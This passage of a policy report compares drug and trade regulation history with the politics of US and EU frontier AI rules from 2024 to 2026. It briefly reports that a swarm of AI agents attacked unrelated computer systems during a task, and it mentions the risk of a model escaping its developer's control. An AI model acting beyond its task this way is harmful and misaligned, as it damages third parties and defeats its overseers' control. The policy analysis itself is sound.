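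These two cases also make disasters seem more likely to produce laws than they are, because people remember the ones that did. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Carpenter and Gisela Sin, notes that scholars now commonly attribute new regulation to a crisis or scandal. But in the early 1950s, when doctors linked the antibiotic chloramphenicol to fatal blood disorders, the FDA settled for a warning label. During the 1962 debate, one senator had a Denver newspaper piece reprinted that mentioned several approved drugs with harmful and sometimes fatal side effects, but none of those drugs had led to a law like the one then before Congress.

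AI harm may be harder to trace to its cause. Investigators linked the deaths in 1937 to one company's product within weeks, and thalidomide caused deformities that doctors rarely saw otherwise. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and its maker withdrew it only in 2004, five years after its approval. Congress did not strengthen the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale until 2007. If a hacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the developer can argue that the hacker would have managed without it. A law requiring developers to keep records and report serious incidents would make that argument easier to check, much as the 1962 law made drug companies report side effects. Such a law might be worth passing early even if it prevented little harm by itself.

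Some AI harm may also be irreversible. Once people around the world have copied a model, nobody can recall it the way the FDA could recall bottles of elixir. In the worst case, a catastrophe would leave no working legislature to learn from it. Supporters of frontier safety rules therefore have to rely on smaller harms and near misses. They can take some encouragement from thalidomide, which was close to a near miss for the United States. An official had kept the drug off the American market, and most of the victims lived abroad. But Americans had seen photographs of the children, and a near miss with no victims anywhere would create much less pressure for a law.

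If serious harm comes late, legislators will have more time to prepare a bill, but Callander warns that by then the industry may be strong enough to block it. The bill may also have been written for an older technology. The test that the 1938 law needed already existed. A few animal experiments, or a brief search of the published research, would have shown that the solvent was poisonous. There is no equally reliable test for whether an AI model will behave dangerously after release, so after an AI disaster, Congress might quickly require developers to prove that their models are safe and then have to accept whatever proof they can produce.

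## How trade liberalization overcame protected industries

Tariffs are the standard example of client politics because a few people gain a lot from them and many lose a little. Yet the average American tariff fell from 59 per cent of the value of taxed imports in 1932 to 12 per cent in 1954, even though the protected industries were organised throughout and consumers never were. Part of the explanation is a 1934 law that changed how the country set tariffs and gave exporters a reason to lobby for lower ones.

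### Smoot-Hawley and the exchange of favours

The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 began as a plan to help farmers and grew into an overhaul of nearly every duty. A House committee heard 1,131 witnesses over 43 days, according to *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* (Irwin, 1998). In *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff* (1935), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider found that industries seldom objected to one another's requests, a pattern he called "reciprocal noninterference". A manufacturer asked for a higher duty on his own product, kept quiet about the duties on his materials, and expected the same courtesy in return.

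Legislators can exchange favours in the same way. Suppose a legislature has five members, each from a district with one industry that wants a tariff. Each tariff would earn its own district's industry $10 million and cost consumers in every district $3 million, or $15 million in all. On its own, each tariff would lose four to one. But if three members agree to support one another's tariffs, each of their districts gains $10 million, pays $9 million and comes out $1 million ahead. The other two districts lose $9 million each. The package passes three to two, although it leaves the country $15 million worse off.

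If all five members join, every district gains $10 million and pays $15 million. Every district would be better off with no tariffs, but a member who was the only one to give up a tariff would lose their district $10 million and save it $3 million.

Smoot-Hawley resembles the three-member deal more than the five-member one. In the House, 92 per cent of Republicans voted for it and 91 per cent of Democrats voted against. Hiscox (1999), in *The Magic Bullet?*, takes this split as evidence that vote trading was not the main force behind the bill, since a universal exchange of favours should have produced a near-unanimous vote. But Irwin and Kroszner (1996), in *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, looked at Senate votes on individual goods and found coalitions of senators whose states had unrelated interests. A good deal of trading had taken place before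 the final party-line vote.

### A formula for a politically chosen tariff

Schattschneider's account explains why industries get tariffs but not why some get much higher ones than others. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman offered an answer in *Protection for Sale*, a 1992 working paper that they published in a journal in 1994. They assumed that politicians care about both the general welfare and the contributions they receive, and that organised industries offer contributions in return for tariffs. The resulting tariff on each product satisfies

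t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] · (z/e)

- t is the tariff as a fraction of the world price.
- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not.
- α is the share of the population with a stake in an organised industry.
- a is how many dollars of contributions politicians value as much as one dollar of general welfare.
- z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports of the same product.
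- e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent.

An organised industry with high output gains more from each price increase, so it gets a higher tariff. A tariff does more damage to the economy when buyers respond strongly to price, so politicians set lower tariffs in those markets.

Suppose 20 per cent of people have a stake in an organised industry (α = 0.2). A shoe industry with a lobby produces four times as much as the country imports (z = 4), and imports fall by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price (e = 2). If a is 9, the right-hand side is (0.8/9.2) × 2, or about 0.174, which gives a tariff of 21 per cent. If a is 49, the tariff is only 3.4 per cent. Without a lobby, and with a at 9, the shoe industry would face a negative tariff of about 4 per cent, so the government would subsidise imported shoes and the industry would do worse than under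 free trade. If everyone had a stake in some organised industry, there would be no tariffs, because the lobbies' members would be paying for one another's protection.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in a paper also called *Protection for Sale*, tested the formula on 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. They measured protection by the share of each industry's imports that faced barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas, and used campaign contributions to decide which industries were organised. The results broadly matched Grossman and Helpman's prediction. Among unorganised industries, those facing more import competition had more protection. Among organised industries, those facing more import competition seemed to have less, but the evidence for this was weak. Adding other characteristics, such as union membership, did not significantly improve the fit.

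Contributions seemed to count surprisingly little. Goldberg and Maggi estimated that general welfare had a weight of about 0.98 in politicians' decisions and contributions about 0.02. Welfare therefore counted about 49 times as much, so a lobby would have to contribute at least $49 million to make up for a policy that cost the public $1 million. The data still ruled out a weight of exactly 1, which means politicians did not consider general welfare alone.

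This is weaker evidence of good government than it seems. Goldberg and Maggi estimated a high weight because protection was low, with only about 13 per cent of imports facing these barriers on average, and in their model low protection has to come mostly from concern for the public. Their estimates also implied, with a wide margin of error, that 84 to 88 per cent of Americans had a stake in an organised industry, which hardly fits the usual picture of a few lobbies facing an unorganised public. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which organised industries got quotas whenever imports surged. The standard test seemed to support Grossman and Helpman there too.

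Protection could also be low because another lobby opposes it. Goldberg and Maggi left out tariffs because governments negotiate them with each other, while the formula describes a government that acts alone. Their test therefore provides little evidence about exporters, who have a direct interest in what other governments offer in return for tariff cuts.

### How the 1934 act changed the procedure

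Before 1934, Congress set each tariff itself, and rates depended on which party was in power. Democrats cut tariffs in 1894 and 1913, and Republicans raised them again in 1897 and 1922. A president could negotiate lower tariffs with another country, but the treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, so foreign governments saw little point in negotiating.

The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut duties by up to half in trade agreements without asking Congress to approve each one. The president's power to make new agreements expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but existing agreements could continue indefinitely. Legislators voted on the whole programme every few years and had fewer chances to trade votes on individual duties, such as those on shoes and sugar, and lower tariffs needed only a simple majority.

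The main change was that the United States now cut its tariffs in exchange for cuts by other countries. Suppose an American tractor maker would earn another $5 million a year if France lowered its tariff on tractors. If Congress votes only on the American wine tariff, the tractor maker has no more reason to lobby than an ordinary consumer. If France will lower its tractor tariff only in exchange for a lower American wine tariff, the company has $5 million a year at stake, which may be enough to satisfy Olson's inequality. The political scientist Michael Gilligan makes this argument in *Empowering Exporters* and tests it on trade laws from 1890 onwards. He concludes that reciprocity helped exporters overcome the free-rider problem, and that their lobbying then changed what politicians preferred.

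Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast (1997), in *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy*, also regard reciprocity as the act's most important innovation. They add that each agreement increased exports, which strengthened support for the next one. A later Congress that wanted to raise tariffs would therefore have to break promises to other countries and take customers away from American companies.

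Nzelibe (2016), in *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution*, disputes a common alternative explanation, that presidents favour freer trade because they answer to the whole country while members of Congress answer to local industries. The record before 1934 supports him. A 1922 law let the president raise or lower duties by as much as 50 per cent without requiring foreign concessions. Presidents used that power 38 times between 1922 and 1929, and 33 of those changes raised duties.

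### How much credit exporters deserve

The 1934 act passed because Democrats had won huge majorities, not because exporters pushed it through. Very few legislators who had supported Smoot-Hawley changed their minds, and Republicans promised in their 1936 platform to repeal the new law. The House committee heard only 17 witnesses, seven of them from the administration. Export associations mostly stayed away because nobody knew how the president would use the new power.

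The exporters mattered when Republicans had to decide whether to keep that promise. In 1945, 43 per cent of Republican senators voted to extend the programme, mostly those from states that exported more than average. Irwin and Kroszner (1997), in *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization*, found that Republicans had become more sensitive to export interests, with little sign that their ideology had changed. The party won Congress in 1946 and could have stopped the international negotiations then under way in Geneva. Instead, its leading senators accepted an "escape clause" that let industries ask for relief if imports caused them serious injury. From 1947 to 1951, the clause led to two tariff increases, on women's fur felt hats and on fur for hatters.

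Hiscox thinks the act gets too much of the credit. The Second World War had ruined many of America's competitors, so even textile and shoe companies were exporting more and had little to fear from imports. With fewer worried producers in their districts, Republicans might have softened their opposition to freer trade even without the act. Import-competing industries survived and fought for exceptions, although Bailey and colleagues suggested that many had disappeared. By 1939 a quarter of taxed imports faced quotas, and later administrations negotiated limits on foreign steel, cars and clothing. The parties also began to switch positions on trade. In the vote on the 1974 trade act, more House Democrats opposed new negotiating powers than supported them.

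Inflation weakens the case further because Smoot-Hawley set many duties as fixed sums rather than percentages. A duty of 10 cents on a product that costs 20 cents is a 50 per cent tariff, but if the price doubles, the tariff falls to 25 per cent without a vote. Irwin calculates that negotiated cuts account for only about 29 per cent of the fall in the average tariff between 1932 and 1954, and attributes most of the rest to rising prices.

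Gilligan's mechanism therefore explains why tariffs stayed low better than it explains how far they fell. If members of Congress had still been trading favours, they could have raised the fixed duties to keep up with prices. The agreements made this harder, and by the late 1940s many exporters would have objected.

### Paying the people who lost

Cheaper imports benefit most people a little, but some workers lose their jobs. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gave President Kennedy the wider negotiating powers he had asked for and created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered these workers retraining and extra income support. The promise of this help made unions more willing to accept the act, but the first rules were so strict that no group of workers qualified until 1969. Congress loosened them in 1974.

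Evaluations of the programme have reached different results. A 2012 study for the Labor Department by Mathematica, a research company, found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers over the following four years, partly because they were in training while others were working. The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared workers using differences in how often government investigators approved applications, which made approval partly a matter of luck. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their advantage had faded by the end. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because people who seek retraining may already have worse prospects than those who don't.

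Even a good programme would have been too small. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some had specialised in products such as furniture and toys, in which Chinese exports were growing fast. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. More exposed places lost more manufacturing jobs, and their wages fell. They attributed about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese imports.

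Government payments rose in these places, but mostly through programmes unrelated to trade. The increase in disability benefits was more than thirty times the increase in Trade Adjustment Assistance. Autor and colleagues later found that the damage lasted well over a decade, because few people moved away and many left the workforce.

Other economists have found that growing exports created enough jobs to offset much of this loss across the country. That does not help a laid-off furniture worker in North Carolina if the new job is at an aircraft plant in Washington State. The losses were concentrated in certain places, which matters because Americans elect legislators and presidents by place. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) found that the more exposed areas moved towards Republican presidential candidates. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022, and the Labor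 Department stopped approving new groups of workers.

### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 emergency-powers law. Several states sued, as did importers including a toy company and a wine importer. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May, and an appeals court agreed in August. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not impose them by claiming a national emergency (Popli 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*).

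The refunds went to the companies that had paid the tariffs at the border. By the end of July, the government had returned about $100 billion of the $166 billion it had collected, according to *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026). The tariffs had cost the average household the equivalent of a $1,000 tax increase in 2025, but consumers who had paid higher prices got nothing back, as Balls & Strikes complains in *The Supreme Court Blocked Trump's Tariffs, But Americans Are Still Paying the Price* (2026). Unlike households, importers with millions of dollars at stake could hire lawyers and prove what they had paid.

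The administration then turned to other trade laws. On 25 November 2026, it proposed tariffs of 15 to 35 per cent on goods from China, the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other countries. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) estimates that the tariffs could cover about three-fifths of American imports. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) cites a forecast that the tariffs will raise the average rate from 12 per cent to more than 14 per cent, about where it was before the ruling. The proposal exempts semiconductors and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea that AI companies need for their data centres.

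Voters had punished Republicans in that month's midterm elections and given Democrats both chambers of Congress. But Trump can veto a bill to repeal the tariffs, and some Democrats support tariffs on China. The House foresaw this problem in 1934 and put a three-year limit on the president's power, because Congress would otherwise need two-thirds of each chamber to take it back from a president who wanted to keep it. The new tariffs rely on section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which has no such time limit.

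Exporters did not prevent any of this. In *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025) offer an explanation based on the strength of exporters in each congressional district. They estimate that in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization, American trade policy gave exporters as much weight as all import-competing industries together. They argue that manufacturing exports later declined, so exporters, the main defenders of low tariffs, lost influence in Congress. This is plausible, but their estimates cover only 2002, and the president imposed the 2025 tariffs without needing a vote in Congress.

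Autor and colleagues (2024) found that Trump's first round of tariffs, in 2018 and 2019, had no clear effect on employment in the industries it protected, while foreign retaliation reduced farm employment. Yet people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for him. A government that wants to restore protection may therefore depend more on grateful voters in a few regions than on the tariffs' economic results.

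### Finding an equivalent of the exporters for AI

Trade history supports Patashnik and Weaver's point that a law needs defenders after it passes. If the pattern holds, a frontier safety law is more likely to last when Congress changes the procedure for setting the rules, combines the rules with something companies want, and gives auditors, insurers or developers that already comply enough at stake to fight repeal.

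Auditors would reliably support a rule that requires audits, but they would have much less money at stake than developers. Suppose the rule costs developers $1 billion a year, of which $100 million goes to auditors, who keep a fifth as profit. The auditors would have $20 million a year at stake, a fiftieth of what developers would save from repeal. They could pay for a few lobbyists, but they could not match the developers' lobbying the way exporters once matched the textile industry's.

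Insurers have more money and a better incentive, since they pay when something goes wrong. However, an insurer that covers a developer for up to $1 billion in damage pays the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion. It would press for rules against common and moderately expensive failures, but it would have no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeded its limit.

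Developers could have the most to lose from repeal if governments recognised one another's safety checks. Suppose a developer must pay $20 million a year in each of three large markets for a separate audit. If all three governments accept an audit from any one of them, the developer saves $40 million a year. Foreign governments would accept an American audit only if they thought it strict enough, so the developer would have a reason to oppose weakening it. Repeal would take away the company's easy access to the other markets, much as ending a trade agreement would have taken away the tractor maker's French customers. However, other governments might agree to accept one another's weak audits. Developers would also gain nothing from the arrangement if those governments had no rules of their own.

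A combined bill could also offer developers a domestic benefit, such as federal preemption of state laws, in exchange for safety duties. This bargain would resemble the 1934 act only if preemption and the duties depended on each other. If developers could keep preemption after a later Congress repealed the duties, they would have no reason to defend the duties.

Changing the procedure is riskier. A law that lets an agency update safety tests without a new vote in Congress would give companies fewer chances to weaken the tests clause by clause. But presidents used their tariff powers to raise duties in the 1920s and in 2025, and a president who disliked safety rules could use a flexible law to make them meaningless. Congress could let the agency tighten the tests but not waive them. California's 2020 privacy measure put a similar limit on the state legislature. Congress could also set penalties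 as a share of revenue, since a fixed fine would shrink relative to a growing company, as inflation reduced the real value of Smoot-Hawley's fixed duties.

The comparison is weakest on the public interest. Exporters wanted lower tariffs, which also helped consumers, whereas auditors might defend a safety rule that made nobody safer. Governments can also check a trade bargain easily, because tariffs are published and exporters notice at once if a foreign customs office charges more. It is harder to check whether a developer has tested a model carefully or only filled in the forms.

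Trade reformers also had eleven years between the 1934 act and the first time a large group of Republican senators voted for it on peacetime terms, and by then a world war had removed much of the foreign competition. A frontier safety law may face a hostile Congress within two years, before auditors have hired staff or insurers have written many policies. Its supporters would be in a stronger position if some auditors and insurers were already working under voluntary standards or state laws when it passed.

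## How AI companies have lined up for and against rules

Truckers lost in 1980 partly because they wanted different things, and AI companies have been at least as divided. Between 2023 and 2026, the companies disagreed about almost every serious proposal to regulate frontier models, and several changed their position.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Only a few companies were large enough to be affected, so by Olson's reasoning they should have found it easy to fight the bill together.

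Most of the companies fought the bill. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and that Congress should deal with the risks it addressed. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. The AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress fifteen months earlier that regulation was "essential". Google and Meta also sent Wiener critical letters.

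Two developers responded differently. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, wrote that California should probably pass the bill. In July, Anthropic offered to support it if Wiener made certain changes. In August, after he had made many of them, the company told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. AI Now treats Anthropic's response as stalling. But Anthropic had named provisions that Wiener could change, so it probably had more influence on the text than the companies that simply opposed the bill.

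The companies' business models explain part of the split. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on servers they control, so they can watch for misuse and switch a model off. Meta released its models for anyone to download, so it could not shut down a copy on someone else's computer. A duty to prevent disasters was therefore more threatening to Meta, even though the bill treated all large developers alike. The difference in business models does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed, since their costs would have been similar.

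Start-ups had little direct reason to worry about the bill, because few of them would ever spend $100 million on training a model. But investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator campaigned against it, arguing that it would discourage new companies and open models. Start-ups form what Olson calls a latent group, but an investor with stakes in hundreds of them may have enough to lose to pay for a campaign alone. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups such as TechNet also opposed the bill.

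Researchers were split. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it. Some of those companies were lobbying against the bill.

Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy". He vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could also be dangerous. The blocking view predicts this result, but the industry needed help from prominent Democrats and did not act as one group.

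### What the companies got removed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to recommend a different approach. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

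| Bill | What legislators removed or weakened | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A new state agency for frontier models; fines for careless practices before they cause harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, among others |
| SB 1047 | Criminal penalties for false statements to the state | Start-ups and investors |
| SB 1047 | The duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | Developers of open models |
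| SB 53 | Independent audits; the main duties for companies with revenue below $500 million | The bill's opponents, including trade groups |
| RAISE Act | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe; most of the fines | Hochul, after lobbying by technology companies |

In New York, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, so publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry it more. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

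Companies softened their positions as the bills became less strict. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI did not, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law meets a small part of that request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed that provision and Meta called the law a positive step. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried in June that the RAISE Act was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, but both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version that Hochul signed. Andreessen Horowitz and the main trade groups opposed both laws.

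By the time SB 53 passed, leading developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and most had done so. The law therefore mainly required them to continue what they had started voluntarily. This gives some support to the view that the largest developers shape rules to suit themselves, although the law's revenue threshold meant it did little to hold back start-ups.

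The blocking view has better support here. As it predicts, the publication duties survived in both states while the ban on risky releases, the audits and most of the penalties did not. But the governors had their own reasons to avoid a strict law, such as keeping AI companies in their states, so not every cut is evidence that lobbying worked.

### Europe's national champions

In the European Union, governments did some of the lobbying for companies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and wrote it mostly around particular uses of AI, such as hiring. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that these developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

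France was protecting Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, and Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) recounts that President Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. A start-up with so few employees would score badly on most of Callander's sources of political power. But Mistral had an unusually good message, because it offered France the hope of a European competitor to the American companies. It also had a former French digital minister as an adviser.

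Large American companies wanted weaker rules too, which put them on the same side as the European start-ups that hoped to replace them. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents Time magazine later published.

They won only part of what they wanted. The Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, imposes some transparency duties on developers of all general-purpose models and adds safety duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Chun and colleagues report that this threshold was a compromise between the Parliament and the Commission, one of which wanted 10^24 and the other 10^26. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations has to test for severe risks, but would not have had to at the higher threshold. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork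 unless they pose systemic risk. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed legislators who had heard Mistral described as Europe's alternative to American technology.

The companies divided again over the code of practice that explains how to comply with these duties. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta and Mistral made opposite choices even though both had released open models and disliked the Act.

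Companies that use AI gained more from the later delays than frontier developers did. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It largely left alone the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Parliament and the member states negotiated over the proposal in 2026. A broad group of manufacturers and other businesses, worried about Europe's competitiveness, persuaded the Commission to act within months, an exception to Smith's finding that united businesses attract attention and often lose.

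### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Until 2026, leading developers mostly debated how light a safety rule should be. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers went much further. In an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,000 employees signed it, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask for an immediate pause, but argued that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

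Many of these employees own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money. They are also hard to replace, which gives them influence that ordinary voters lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that his company uses this influence by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A developer may therefore support a safety rule partly to keep its staff.

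The heads of the companies followed in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, among those calling for restraint.

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

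- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and asked governments to make other frontier developers match it. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

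Basu reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed with Sacks that the companies could slow down by themselves. An example with made-up numbers shows why a company might sincerely want a law and still refuse to go first. Suppose four developers each lose $1 billion by delaying their next model for three months, and another $4 billion in sales if any rival doesn't wait. Each developer's delay also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $750 million to each of the four.

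| One developer | The other three | Its gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Do not wait | −$4.25 billion |
| Waits | Wait | +$2 billion |
| Does not wait | Wait | +$2.25 billion, plus customers taken from the others |
| Does not wait | Do not wait | 0 |

All four developers are better off if everyone waits, but each does better by not waiting, whatever the others do. The delay is a collective good, and each developer is tempted to free-ride. A law that binds them all solves the problem. Sacks's challenge is fairer when a safety measure costs little, because a company that thinks the danger is serious should be willing to take such a measure alone.

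The joint call came from four competitors, so it is hard to explain as a plot by one leading company, though all four could gain an advantage over everyone else. Basu reports that venture capitalists and other allies of President Trump saw the warnings as a way for dominant companies to lock in favourable rules. Noah (2026), writing in the left-leaning *New Republic*, shared some of this suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

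The White House offered a voluntary agreement instead of a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and police themselves. Meta signed too, although Basu had not named it among the companies calling for a slower pace. Its signing is what one would expect if companies disagreed mainly about being bound. A voluntary accord places little burden on a reluctant company, but it doesn't assure a company that fears its rivals that they will keep their word. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

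### Anthropic's private draft and public proposals

Anthropic lobbied for regulation over the same months. In June, Amodei publicly argued for mandatory testing of frontier models and for letting the government block dangerous ones (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it represented the company's June proposals.

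Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only in response to a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

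Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would owe no deference to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, complained that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

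The evaluators could certify themselves, and the government could never set standards for them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could choose to pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. An evaluator that failed too many models would soon have no customers, even if no payment depended on a passing result.

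The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, while leaving child safety laws alone. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier. Hashim acknowledges that the draft had good provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that help build their successors. He thinks the rest came from a company that the Trump administration had targeted and now wanted protection from the government. That explanation is plausible, and it differs from the usual accusation of regulatory capture, because those other provisions would have done little to keep start-ups out of the market. They would have made it harder for officials to act against any developer, including Anthropic.

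After safety groups protested, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the language on state laws. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June proposals in legislative form and that some newer ideas, such as those on pacing, were not ready to be turned into law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept, even if it would prefer something stronger.

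Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asked for much more.

| | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Evaluators certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| Blocking a model | Only through a court, for an imminent risk above a fixed size | The government may block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure |
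| State laws on frontier models | Federal law overrides them | States may go further in most areas |

The essay also opposes weakening developers' existing liability for harm. It proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors, and that an agency be able to extend the wait.

In December, Amodei said that he had not read the October text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also acknowledged mistakes in the process. If his account is right, the essay is a better guide to his own views than the draft is. But legislators had received the draft, so in October Anthropic asked for different provisions in private than in public, and his essays are an unreliable guide to what the company asks for in Washington.

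### Responses to the November proposals

Other companies joined the new appeal. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds Microsoft. According to its summary, OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

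Researchers who worry about catastrophe thought the plan was too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supported the testing requirements and the waiting period, but wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improved model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. He expected that postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

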